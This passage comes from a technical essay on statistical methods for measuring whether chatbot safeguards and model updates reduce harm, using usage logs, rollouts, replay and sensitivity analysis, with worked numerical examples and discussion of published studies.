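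If the provider still has the prompts, it can measure some of what its summaries lost. Reviewers could label the detail suspected to be missing in a random sample of matched pairs, without knowing which conversations had the safeguard. They might find that 30% of the conversations with the safeguard asked for something dangerous, compared with 20% of their partners. If such requests raised the harm rate by 5 percentage points, the remaining bias would be about half a percentage point.

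## Whether comparable uses exist with and without the safeguard

Matching can't estimate the safeguard's effect unless the log contains similar conversations with and without it, even if the distance keeps every confounder. The third premise, overlap, requires the propensity score e(x) to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of conversation. *Strict overlap* adds a margin η: η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η. If η is 0.05, the safeguard is present in between 5% and 95% of conversations of every kind. Without a margin, a single conversation may be the only match for thousands of others.

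Nearest-neighbour matching doesn't test for overlap. Lanners and colleagues set no limit on how far away the K nearest neighbours can be, so every conversation gets matches both with and without the safeguard, even if none of them resembles it.

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) points out that recording more covariates makes hidden confounding less likely but overlap harder to achieve. It proves that strict overlap limits the average difference in covariate means between the two groups, and that the limit tightens as covariates are added. Suppose that 200 unrelated yes-or-no features each occur in 55% of conversations with the safeguard and 45% of those without it, and that the two groups are the same size. Together, these small differences are almost enough to identify which group a conversation belongs to. A typical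 conversation with the safeguard would have a propensity score of about 98%, compared with about 55% if there were only ten such features.

A learned distance can help, because uses with and without the safeguard need to overlap only on the confounders. If only ten of the 200 features affect harm, the analyst can ignore the other 190. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) also recommends removing instrumental variables, such as the data centre in the earlier example, when overlap is poor.

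### Calipers and trimming

A *caliper* is the maximum distance allowed for a match, and the analyst drops any conversation that has no partner within it. With LCM, the analyst can set the caliper based on how much error they can tolerate. If the linear model is right, the coefficients in the earlier hand calculation imply that two matched conversations' expected harm rates without the safeguard differ by at most 0.8 times the distance between them. A caliper of 0.025 therefore keeps the difference within 2 percentage points.

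*Trimming* means dropping units with propensity scores close to 0 or 1, which have few comparable units in the other group. This changes the population the estimate describes. Suppose 10,000 conversations had a strict filter. Of these, 4,000 came from accounts with a previous ban, which always get the filter, and 6,000 came from other accounts, which get it about half the time. The filter lowers the harm rate by 10 percentage points for previously banned accounts and 1 point for the others, so the average effect on the treated is −4.6 points. Trimming removes the previously banned accounts, and the estimate becomes −1 point.

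The estimate of −1 point is correct for the accounts that remain after trimming, but the provider probably built the filter for the accounts that were removed. Reporting only this figure would make the filter look nearly useless, so the analyst should also report how many conversations were dropped and describe the accounts they came from.

### A filter that refuses everything above a threshold

A fixed rule for assigning a treatment can leave no overlap between treated and untreated cases. *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) raises this risk for software that guides medical decisions. If a chatbot's filter refuses every prompt with a risk score of 0.8 or more and lets the model answer the rest, no score has both refused and answered prompts. Trimming on the propensity score would then remove every prompt in the log.

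Suppose the outcome is whether the user makes another forbidden request within a week. After an answer, the chance is half the risk score, so it is 40% at a score of 0.8 and 45% at 0.9. After a refusal, it is 40% at any score. Refusing prompts scored at 0.9 therefore lowers the rate by 5 points. But the nearest answered prompts have scores just under 0.8 and a rate of about 40%, so matching finds no effect.

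The regression correction from the previous section would estimate the effect correctly here, by extending the straight line from below 0.8 up to 0.9. But suppose the rate after an answer levelled off at 40% once the distance passed the threshold. The true effect would then be zero, but the log would be the same because it contains no answered prompts above 0.8, so no statistical method could distinguish the two cases from this log alone.

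The log can be used to compare prompts just below and just above the threshold, since prompts scored at 0.799 and 0.801 should be nearly alike. This comparison, called a *regression discontinuity design*, estimates the effect only for prompts near the threshold. In this example, that effect is zero whether or not refusals work for prompts scored at 0.9.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this design on 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook scored each comment for violence and incitement, hid it above one threshold and deleted it above a higher one. The thresholds were not strict, since users could report a comment below them and other systems could spare one above them. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

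effect at the threshold = jump in the average outcome / jump in the probability of deletion

For example, if crossing the threshold raises the probability of deletion from 10% to 70% and lowers later violations by 0.06 per user, the estimated effect of a deletion is −0.06 / 0.60 = −0.1 violations.

Among users without a recent violation, deleting a comment reduced the number of further comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the next seven days by 0.12 per user, about half the average of 0.23 just below the threshold. Users also wrote 4.6 fewer comments that week, compared with an average of 13. The drop in commenting had faded by four weeks, but the reduction in violations persisted. Hiding comments had no clear effect.

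These results are credible evidence about real moderation, but they cover only comments near each threshold. They also compare deletion with hiding, because Facebook normally hid comments that scored just below the deletion threshold. The effect of deleting a comment rather than leaving it visible could be larger.

A chatbot provider could use the same design if it logs the risk score of every prompt. The main danger is that users reword refused prompts until one gets through, which would put unusually persistent users just below the threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used only each user's first comment near the threshold, and using only first attempts would help too. The estimate would be most useful for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly. The provider could learn about a wider range, without answering any prompt it now refuses, by randomly refusing half of the prompts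 scored between 0.7 and 0.8.

### A new version for everyone at midnight

When a provider replaces a model for all users at midnight, the date determines exposure. If the analyst treats the date as a covariate, there is no overlap. If the analyst leaves it out, conversations before and after midnight may look comparable, but the estimate will include the effects of anything else that changed at that time.

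Suppose the switch happens on the first day of the school holidays. The share of conversations with a harmful request falls from 10% to 8% because students are doing other things, and the new version has no effect on requests. The matched difference is then

effect of the version + change over time = 0 + (−2) = −2 points

and the provider credits the new version with a fifth of all harmful requests. The log contains only the sum, so −2 is equally consistent with a version that raised the rate by 1 point while the holidays lowered it by 3.

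LCM can't estimate the difference between the two periods, because it fits one outcome model to the conversations before midnight and another to those after. A covariate that marks the period is always 0 in the first set and always 1 in the second, so neither model can estimate a coefficient for it. The 2-point fall appears only in the models' baseline rates, which LCM doesn't use in its distance.

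The exact date varies within each period, so LASSO may give it a weight if harmful requests were already rising or falling from day to day. The nearest partners would then come from the days on either side of midnight. This reduces the bias from slow trends but not from sudden changes on launch day, which is why Tribbia rejects comparisons around a launch date.

Matching can correct for a change in who uses the system. If harmful requests fell only because fewer students logged in, and the log identifies student accounts, comparing students with students would remove the bias. It wouldn't help if the same students asked for different things during the holidays. If the outcome is harmful replies instead of harmful requests, the analyst can also match on the opening prompt, as long as the new version didn't change how users write it.

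Usage can change substantially within a few months. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) compared a million conversations on its Claude chatbot from one week in February 2026 with a sample from the previous November. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations. According to Anthropic, it fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where term was in session. The February week also coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and with Super Bowl advertisements that brought in many first-time users. An analyst who simply compared usage before and after the release would attribute all of these changes to the model.

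### Rollouts that leave a comparison group

A *staged rollout* gives the safeguard to some accounts earlier than others, so the analyst can compare accounts with and without it on the same dates, when any holidays affect both groups. If the provider chooses the order at random, the early weeks are a randomised experiment and matching is optional. If paying customers go first, the comparison works only when payment is unrelated to harm among otherwise similar accounts, or when the analyst can correct for the difference using data from before the rollout.

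A *regional rollout* has the same problem with geography. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT's age prediction on January 20, 2026. OpenAI said the European Union would follow "in the coming weeks" because of regional requirements. European accounts could serve as a comparison group during those weeks, but Europeans may differ from other users in language, laws and school calendars, and matching cannot find a European account that had the safeguard at the time.

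An *opt-in rollout* leaves users with and without the safeguard in every region, but people who choose a stricter mode probably differ from those who don't in ways the log may not record. The provider can reduce this problem by choosing at random whom to invite. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes these *encouragement designs*, in which the effect is the difference in outcomes between invited and uninvited users, divided by the difference in uptake. Suppose 20% of invited users turn on the stricter mode, nobody else can, and the harm rate is 4.8% among all invited users and 5% among the rest. The estimated effect is −0.2 percentage points / 0.2 = −1 percentage point for users who accept an invitation. This assumes the invitation has no effect of its own, such as reminding users that the company is watching.

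### Difference-in-differences

When the early and late groups differ from the start, the analyst can compare how much each one changed:

effect = (change in the group that got the safeguard) − (change in the group that did not)

Suppose the share of harmful replies falls from 10% to 6% in countries that get a safeguard and from 9% to 7% in countries still waiting for it. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of −4 − (−2) = −2 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison in the first group would give −4, and a comparison of the two groups after the launch would give −1.

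This method, *difference-in-differences*, allows the two groups to have different harm rates but assumes *parallel trends*, which *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines as a gap between the groups that would have stayed constant without the treatment. A school holiday in only one group would violate this assumption. With Anthropic's coursework figures, the same calculation gives −12 − (−5) = −7 points for the countries on break. If an AI provider had launched a safeguard only in those countries, those 7 points would have looked like the safeguard's effect.

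Data from before the launch can show whether the gap was stable, but not whether it would have stayed stable. If the gap was already growing steadily, *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* proposes extending that trend past the launch. For example, if the gap had grown by half a point a month, the analyst would expect another half point in the next month and count only any change beyond that as an effect. This assumes a constant trend instead of a constant gap, which can also be wrong.

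Parallel trends also depend on the scale. If a holiday halves harm everywhere, a group with a rate of 10% falls by 5 points and a group with a rate of 4% falls by 2. If the first group had a safeguard that did nothing, the difference-in-differences estimate of its effect would still be −3 points. Matching can help because harm rates that were similar before the launch should fall by similar amounts. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the AI coding tool Cursor, combined the two methods by matching software projects on their history before adoption and then comparing how they changed. An analyst could match accounts in the same way with a learned distance, using each account's change in harmful replies as the outcome.

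Staggered launches need extra care because the standard regression can use groups that already have the safeguard as controls for groups that get it later. Suppose a filter's effect in the first region grows from −2 to −4 points as users learn what it blocks. In the same month, a second region gets the filter, and its harm rate also falls by 2 points. The comparison then shows no effect in the second region. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* avoids this by using an estimator that predicts, from observations not yet treated, what would have happened without treatment.

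According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), staggering start times makes some versions of the parallel-trends assumption partly testable, while the assumption is untestable when all treated units start at once. Staggered designs also commonly assume *no anticipation*, which *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) defines to mean that a unit's outcomes before treatment are the same as if it were never treated. An advance announcement could violate this assumption if users in regions still waiting for the safeguard rush to make requests that it will soon block.

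### Interrupted time series

With no comparison group, the analyst can still extend the trend from before a launch and see whether the outcome departs from it. An *interrupted time series* does this with a model such as

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Aₜ + d·(t − t₀)·Aₜ + error

where t is the day, t₀ the launch day, and Aₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The coefficient c is the immediate jump and d is the change in slope. This corrects for a steady trend that began before the launch, but a holiday that starts on launch day still goes into c.

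In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI companions, and scored how positive the words were. Positivity had been rising by 0.00017 a day before the release and fell by 0.00033 a day afterwards, with only a small immediate change. Posts about model changes rose sharply, and users interviewed for the study also described the update as disruptive.

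The interviews make it believable that GPT-5 upset many members, but the time series is weaker evidence than it seems. Members also discussed the automatic rerouting of conversations to safer models, which OpenAI began testing only in late September, so the later slope reflects more than GPT-5. The mix of posts may also have changed over the series. Lee and colleagues collected the forum's highest-rated posts and its newest posts in late 2025, then added more posts by the same users. The earlier part of the series probably contains more of the popular posts, which could make the forum appear to grow gloomier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the jump in posts about model changes is not causal evidence, yet conclude that the release probably caused the other shifts. That conclusion is too strong for a study of one forum with no comparison group.

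Frequent releases make it harder to isolate the effect of any one. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares Reddit posts before and after model releases, and generally limits its windows to the shortest gap between releases from the same company. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 came out three days apart, so the study used a longer window for OpenAI.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, looked for changes in the slope of topic frequency at twelve model releases, using 137,154 Reddit posts. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for mental health support began rising soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The method assumes that a topic's frequency would otherwise have stayed roughly constant, which is doubtful for a product with a fast-growing user base. Dai and colleagues present the method as a way to notice possible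 harms early and leave formal causal claims to further analysis. It is well suited to noticing harms because a provider can investigate a warning before knowing its cause.

### Comparing users within one version

Tribbia's *within-version estimator* looks for a comparison inside a global rollout. A new model may improve more at coding than at creative writing, so users who mostly code get a different quality of service from users who mostly write. For user i at time t, the quality experienced is

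Qᵢₜ = Σ꜀ wᵢ꜀ · q꜀,ᵥ₍ₜ₎

where wᵢ꜀ is the share of the user's past activity in task category c, and q꜀,ᵥ₍ₜ₎ is the rated quality of the current version v at that task. Tribbia subtracts the average for all users on the same version, then estimates how the remaining differences relate to engagement. A separate term for each version absorbs whatever affected everyone at its launch, such as advertising. The task shares come from an earlier period, so that users who take up coding because the model improved at it don't change their own exposure.

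Tribbia tested the estimator on synthetic data for 100,000 users over 26 weeks, with three model versions and a true effect of 1.0 on whether users were active. The estimates recovered 81–88% of that effect. Leaving out the version terms reduced recovery to 63%, and using current instead of past task shares reduced it to 62%.

The shortfall arises because a few weeks of past use are a noisy measure of what a user does later. Tribbia estimated the reliability of the task shares at 0.861 by correlating them across periods, then divided the original estimate of 0.876 by that reliability to get 1.017. The corrected 95% confidence interval, from 0.915 to 1.109, includes the true value.

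The same correction made two other estimates worse. For session length, where the true effect was 0.400, it moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459. For the chance of a user leaving, where the true effect was −0.600, it moved the estimate from −0.817 to −0.949. Tribbia concludes that the right correction depends on the type of outcome and model. An analyst with a real log wouldn't know the true effects, and so couldn't tell which estimates the correction had made worse.

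The larger doubt is whether coders and writers are comparable. In the synthetic data, quality ratings rose from 3.50 to 4.41 for coding and from 2.79 to 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who only codes therefore had a quality advantage of 0.71 before the updates and 0.64 after them. The estimator uses this gap, and would still give a result if every task had improved equally. It assumes that coders and writers with similar subscriptions and past engagement would be equally active if quality were the same. But programmers may simply use a chatbot more because of their jobs. The synthetic data had no such difference built in, so the test shows that the calculation works when the assumption holds, but can't show whether it holds for real users.

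A provider could adapt the idea to refusals. Suppose a new version's refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points for biology prompts and stays the same for cooking prompts. A user whose past prompts were half about biology would then face a refusal rate about 5 percentage points higher. The analyst could compare the change in that user's activity with the change for a user who asks only about cooking. This would be safer than comparing their activity levels, but it would miss any effect that all users share, such as a general loss of trust in the product.

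### What before-and-after figures from live traffic can show

OpenAI compared live traffic before and after an update to reach the estimate mentioned in the first section, that undesired replies in sensitive conversations fell by 65% to 80%. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, 2025, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to October 3.

Several other things changed during those weeks. In late September, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI attributes the fall for suicide and self-harm to both "additional safeguards and the improved model". Many students also returned to school between August and October.

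The mix of conversations that OpenAI counts as sensitive could have changed too. OpenAI explains that these conversations are so rare that detecting a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 flagged conversations include 200 difficult ones, where the model replies badly 50% of the time, and 800 mild ones, where it replies badly 5% of the time. The overall rate is 14%. If only 100 of every 1,000 are difficult later, the same model has a rate of 9.5%, an apparent improvement of about a third. Virtually all the difficult conversations would have to disappear to produce a 65% fall without any change in the model. A shift in the mix could therefore exaggerate OpenAI's result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

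OpenAI's offline tests also suggest an improvement. They compare the old and new versions of GPT-5 on the same difficult conversations, so holidays and changes in traffic can't affect the result. The share of replies that an automated grader rated acceptable rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. However, OpenAI built the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. This selection favours any new model, because even one that is no better overall will probably fail on somewhat different cases. Together with the traffic figures, these results make a real improvement very likely, but they don't establish its size in ordinary use.

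A provider can get closer to that size by drawing a random sample of opening prompts from both periods and running each one through both versions. This gives the first reply each user would have received from the other version, so overlap is no longer a problem for that reply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* reports that everyday answers remained broadly comparable in an internal comparison of replies with and without a later safeguard. Such tests are possible only if the old version is still available, and they can't show how users would have responded to the other reply. For outcomes such as whether users rephrase a request or leave, the provider still needs people who used the product without the safeguard while others used it with the safeguard.

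## When users differ in ways the log does not record

People who use a product with a safeguard may differ from those who use it without one in ways the log doesn't record. The argument's fourth premise, no hidden confounding, rules this out. It is the hardest premise to defend in safety work, because users' intentions can affect both the outcome and which version they use, and no log records intentions directly.

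### Two users with the same prompt

Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in the same words, which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Their accounts are equally old and have equally clean histories, but one person is curious and the other wants to hurt someone. The provider has made a stricter new version the default but lets users switch back to the old one. The curious person keeps the default. The malicious person switches back after reading that the new version refuses more.

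Both users have the same recorded covariates, so the learned distance between their conversations is zero whatever the weights are, as is any other distance computed from those covariates. The two conversations also have the same prognostic and propensity scores. A balance check shows no problem with the pair, reviewers who read the opening prompts see identical text, and a larger log only adds more pairs of this kind.

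Suppose the log has 2,000 such conversations, half from curious users and half from malicious ones. The outcome is whether the user gets usable harmful instructions before the conversation ends. The new version has no effect on this outcome. With either version, 5% of curious users stumble on the instructions, and 25% of malicious users get them by pushing.

| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
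| Curious users | 800 | 200 |
| Malicious users | 200 | 800 |
| Harmful outcomes, curious users | 40 | 10 |
| Harmful outcomes, malicious users | 50 | 200 |
| Harmful outcomes, all users | 90 (9%) | 210 (21%) |

Matching gives an estimate of −12 percentage points for a version that has no effect. The log would look the same if all the users were alike and the new version had cut the rate from 21% to 9%, so an analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from the log alone. The bias would be in the opposite direction if staff moved suspicious accounts to the stricter version without recording why.

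A malicious user may reveal their intentions later in the conversation, but the analyst can't safely match on messages sent after the starting moment.

Whether a confounder is hidden also depends on who holds the data. Public chat datasets such as WildChat have no account records, so an outside researcher cannot adjust for a user's previous ban, although the provider can. Neither can see what a user has asked a competitor's chatbot.

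### When replay makes matching unnecessary

Hidden intentions don't matter if the outcome is the first reply. The curious and the malicious user sent the same words, so a version with no other information about them draws its reply to each from the same distribution. Running the same prompts through both versions, which the previous section suggested as a way to handle missing overlap, also avoids hidden confounding. Replies in this *replay* vary randomly, but the provider can average out the variation by running each prompt several times.

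Replay is therefore better than matching for a question such as "does the new version give fewer harmful first replies to last month's prompts?" It doesn't need a distance, a propensity score or the fourth premise. But the replayed system must receive everything the live one received, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents and any stored memories of the user. If the live system used a memory that the replay lacks, differences between users can affect the comparison again.

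Replay can't show how users would have reacted, though, so outcomes such as whether they rephrase a request or leave still call for matching.

### Adding a small experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis show how a provider can measure such reactions by combining replay with a small randomised experiment. Their setting has five variables:

- X, the context, such as the prompt and any documents supplied with it
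- U, the user's hidden state, such as their intentions or tastes
- A, the model version that handles the request
- M, the reply
- Y, the outcome, such as a rating or what the user does next

In the paper's causal graph, unrecorded differences between users (U) affect both the version (A) and the outcome (Y), so the log is confounded. The version affects the reply (M), which affects the outcome. The graph has no arrow from U to M, because the model responds only to its input, and none from A to Y, because the version affects the outcome only through the reply. The second assumption could fail if a label on the screen, such as "strict mode", changed users' behaviour whatever the reply said.

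The provider has three sources of data. The usage log is large, but users chose their own versions. The experiment assigned versions at random, but it is small. The simulator can replay any version on any stored context, but it produces only replies, not outcomes.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- **A1.** The experiment assigns versions at random.
- **A2.** Replay produces replies with the same probabilities as the live system, and it produces only replies that could also have occurred in the experiment.
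- **A3.** The log and the experiment measure the same outcome. A given user who gets a given reply to a given prompt has the same chance of each outcome in the log, in the experiment, and if the provider imposed a version on everyone.
- **A4.** Once the context and the version are fixed, the user's hidden state has no influence on the reply.
- **A5.** The contexts in the experiment have the same distribution as those in the population of interest.

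Let r*(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment among people with context x who received reply m. The theorem states that the average outcome in context x if everyone used version a is

q(x, a) = E[ r*(x, M) ], with M drawn by replaying version a on x

and that the overall value of version a, μ(a), is the average of q(X, a) over all contexts.

The proof has four steps:

1. By A1, the version in the experiment is unrelated to U among people with the same context. By A4, the reply carries no further information about U. The people who received a particular reply are therefore a fair sample of everyone with that context, and r* averages over the right mix of users.
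2. By A3, r* is also the average outcome that each reply would have if the provider imposed a version on everyone.
3. By A2, replay gives the correct probability of each reply under version a. Averaging r* over those replies gives q(x, a).
4. By A5, averaging q over the experiment's contexts gives μ(a).

In one example, half the people who send the chemicals prompt are malicious. Each person gets either a detailed or a general reply, and the outcome is whether their next message asks for something forbidden.

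| | Curious users | Malicious users | r*, from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request after a detailed reply | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Forbidden request after a general reply | 5% | 25% | 15% |

In replay, the old version gives a detailed reply 90% of the time and the new one 30%. The rate of forbidden requests is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 15% = 28.5% for the old version and 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 15% = 19.5% for the new one, so the new version lowers the rate by 9 points.

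If users sort themselves between versions as before, the raw difference in the log is −28.2 points. Replay doesn't fix this without the experiment. Most of the people in the log who saw a detailed reply were malicious users on the old version, so the logged rate is 36% after a detailed reply and only 10.5% after a general one. Combining these rates with replay gives −15.3 points, still far from −9.

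The proof doesn't use the log. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that the log can reduce the error in an estimate but can't make the comparison valid. Replay is less essential than their wording suggests, because randomisation already lets us identify the average effect for versions in the experiment by comparing mean outcomes. Replay makes the estimate more precise, since every randomised label helps to estimate how people react to a kind of reply, whichever version wrote it. The same reasoning should extend to a new version that wasn't in the experiment, as long as its replies resemble ones people saw there, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

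The theorem covers only one reply to one request. In a longer conversation, the user's second message depends on their intentions, and the model's second reply depends on that message. U then affects the later replies even when the opening prompt and the version are fixed, which violates A4. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where much of the harm comes from people who rephrase a request until the model complies.

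### How useful a confounded log can be

In a benchmark on news summaries, Jin and Syrgkanis compared ways of combining log and experimental data. They took 48 difficult articles and 20 summarising systems, and had an AI judge score each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four invented types of user gave these scores different weights. A user's type also influenced which system they chose in the log, but the estimators did not have access to this information. The logs had 2,000 or 20,000 records and the experiments had 20 or 200. All the records were resampled from the same stored summaries, so no real person chose a system.

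Each method recommended a system for articles it hadn't seen. A method's *regret* is the score lost by using the system it recommends instead of the best system for that article. Across 48 combinations of data size, confounding and scoring rule, a method that pooled the log with the experiment had 4.8% more regret on average than the best method in each setting. Using the log alone led to 7.9% more regret, and using the experiment alone led to 8.8% more.

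The confounded log did slightly better than the valid experiment, partly because the experiment had only 20 randomised labels. With a log of 2,000 records and a simple scoring rule, average regret was 0.0128 for the log alone and 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised labels, the experiment's regret fell to 0.0121, slightly below the log's.

The other likely reason is that the confounding was mild. All four types of user valued the same four qualities and differed only in the weights, so a summary that pleased one type usually pleased the others. A second scoring rule made each type care mostly about its favourite quality and reward only near-perfect scores. Under that rule the experiment alone had the lowest regret, 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the pooled method and 0.048 for the log alone. Curious users probably differ more from malicious users than readers who prefer short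 summaries do from readers who prefer thorough ones, so the good result for the log is weak evidence about safeguards.

Picking the best system is easier than measuring an effect, because a log that overstates every system's score by the same amount still ranks the systems correctly. Jin and Syrgkanis also measured the error in each system's estimated average score, using 20,000 log records and 100 to 800 randomised labels. The typical error was 0.048 for both the log alone and the pooled method. It was 0.020 for a method that used the log only to find useful features of the text and then learned the scores from the experiment, although that method had been by far the worst at recommending systems, with 78% excess regret. For estimating a safeguard's average effect, the errors in average scores matter more than the recommendation results.

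### Randomness already in the system

A provider may have useful experiments it never planned, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The same borderline prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, call each such event a *micro experiment*, with a single participant. They show how to combine many of them into an estimate that stays valid when users differ in ways the log doesn't record. Their method requires the log to also contain a reply that the system could have shown but didn't.

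Suppose that a log contains three kinds of prompt, which the analyst can't tell apart:

| Kind of prompt | Conversations | Chance of refusal | Users who leave after a refusal | Users who leave after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,000 | 0% | – | 10% |
| Borderline | 400 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Blatant | 1,000 | 100% | 40% | – |

Of the 1,200 users who were refused, 460 (38%) left, compared with 140 (12%) of the 1,200 who got an answer. The raw difference is about 27 points, mostly because people who send blatant prompts tend to leave whether or not they are refused.

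Now suppose the system drafts two replies to every prompt and shows one at random. The analyst keeps only the conversations in which one draft refuses and the other answers, about 200 in total, all with borderline prompts. Of the 100 users who saw the refusal, 30 leave, and of the 100 who saw the answer, 20 leave. Hidden traits influence which users are among the 200, but the draft each of them sees is chosen at random, so the 10-point difference is the true effect for borderline prompts.

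The estimate doesn't cover prompts that the model always refuses or always answers. This gap matters less for judging a slightly stricter policy, which would mostly change the replies to borderline prompts. The estimate applies to refusals as the system writes them, including any usual apology or explanation.

Routing can supply the same kind of evidence. If the software sends a risky prompt to a stricter configuration with probability 0.9 and to the normal one with probability 0.1, the log should record those probabilities. The analyst can then weight each conversation by one over the probability of being sent to the configuration it got.

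When the log has no probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by replay. If the model refused a user's prompt, the analyst reruns that prompt until the model has refused r times. If this takes N runs, N/r is an unbiased estimate of one over the chance of a refusal. For a prompt that the model refuses a quarter of the time, r = 5 takes 20 runs on average. Athey and colleagues recommend setting r between five and ten and dropping prompts for which the model almost always does the same thing.

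This works only if the replay uses the same model version, instructions and randomness setting as the live system. Athey and colleagues suggest checking that, of the prompts the model refuses in about 30% of replays, it also refused about 30% in live use. A clear mismatch means that the replayed system differs from the one users had.

The evidence for the method consists of proofs and an invented example, so it doesn't show how well the method works on real chat logs. Random variation in the wording of replies also doesn't help when users choose the version themselves, because their choice isn't random. A provider could fix this by having both versions draft a reply and showing one at random, but that would require a new experiment.

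### Negative controls

An analyst who has no randomness to use can still look for signs of hidden confounding. A *negative control outcome* is one that the safeguard can't affect but the same confounders do affect. *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) gives an example from research on flu vaccines. A vaccine can't prevent injuries, but people who look after their health may be more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to be hospitalized for any reason. If vaccinated people are also hospitalized less often for injuries, part of the vaccine's apparent benefit probably comes from differences between the people who get it and those who don't. The paper credits Rosenbaum (1992) with a similar test for matched groups.

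For a filter that blocks only dangerous biology requests, requests for help with credit-card fraud could serve as the control. Suppose that matched users with the filter make harmful biology requests 3 percentage points less often than users without it, and fraud requests 2 points less often. The second gap suggests that users with the filter were already less inclined to misuse the product. If hidden confounding adds the same amount to both gaps, the filter's effect is −3 − (−2) = −1 point. That is a strong assumption, and the test also requires that the filter have no effect on fraud requests. It may have one, because someone whose biology request is refused may stop using the chatbot altogether.

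A *negative control exposure* can't affect the outcome, but it shares confounders with the real exposure. Air pollution research can use future pollution, which can't affect people's health today. In a staged rollout, the equivalent is whether an account will get the safeguard next month. If the accounts that will get it already produce less harm than their matched partners, the two groups differ in some way that the covariates miss.

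Athey and colleagues propose another such control, a placebo test that uses the reply a user never saw. In the example with three kinds of prompt, among users who got an answer, 20% of those whose unshown draft was a refusal left, compared with 11% of those whose unshown draft was also an answer. A draft that users never saw can't make them leave, so the 9-point gap shows that the users or their prompts differed. An analyst could run this test after matching on a learned distance. If unshown refusals still predict who leaves, the distance does not account for some confounder.

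A negative control that shows no effect is only mildly reassuring, because it detects only the confounders it shares with the real comparison. For example, malicious users who avoid a biology filter may have no interest in fraud, so a negative control based on fraud could miss them. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) also covers ways to reduce or remove the bias. With one negative control exposure and one negative control outcome, the analyst can in principle recover the true effect, but the two controls must together carry enough information about the hidden confounder, which is hard to establish for something as varied as human intentions.

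### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* accepts that a confounder may be missing and asks how much it could change the answer. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a limit that works with flexible machine-learning models. If θ is the true average effect and θₛ is the effect estimated from the recorded covariates, then with enough data

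|θ − θₛ| ≤ |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · S

The analyst can compute S from the log, but the other three terms describe the hidden confounder and are a matter of judgement.

- **S** sets the scale. It is √(E[(Y − gₛ)²] · E[αₛ²]). Here gₛ is the expected outcome given the safeguard and the recorded covariates, and αₛ is the weight T/e(X) − (1 − T)/(1 − e(X)), where e(X) is the propensity score.
- **C_Y** measures the link with the outcome. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder would explain.
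- **C_D** measures the link with the safeguard. C_D² is the proportional increase in the average of 1/(e(1 − e)) when the propensity score also takes the confounder into account.
- **ρ** is the correlation between two errors that come from leaving the confounder out, one in the expected outcome and one in the weights. It lies between −1 and 1, and a cautious analyst sets |ρ| to 1.

In the two-user example, the harm rates in the log are 9% and 21%, so the remaining variation in the outcome is ½(0.09 × 0.91 + 0.21 × 0.79) = 0.1239. Half the conversations are on each version, so every weight is 2 or −2 and the average of αₛ² is 4. Therefore S = √(0.1239 × 4) = 0.704.

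Knowing the user's intentions would change the expected outcome by 4 points in 80% of conversations and by 16 points in the other 20%. The variance this explains is the mean squared change, 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0064. Dividing by 0.1239 gives C_Y² = 0.052, so C_Y = 0.227.

Without knowledge of intentions, everyone's propensity score is 0.5 and 1/(e(1 − e)) is 4. With it, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 and the figure is 6.25. So C_D² = 6.25/4 − 1 = 0.5625 and C_D = 0.75. In this example ρ is exactly 1. The limit is

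1 × 0.227 × 0.75 × 0.704 = 0.12

or 12 percentage points, which is the whole of the apparent effect. The estimate of −12 becomes a range from −24 to 0, and the true effect of zero lies at its edge. Intentions explain only about 5% of the remaining variation in harm, yet they are enough to make a useless safeguard look highly effective.

A real analyst would have to guess C_Y and C_D. One way to choose C_D is to start from a belief about odds. If Λ is the largest factor by which the confounder could multiply or divide anyone's odds of having the safeguard, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that

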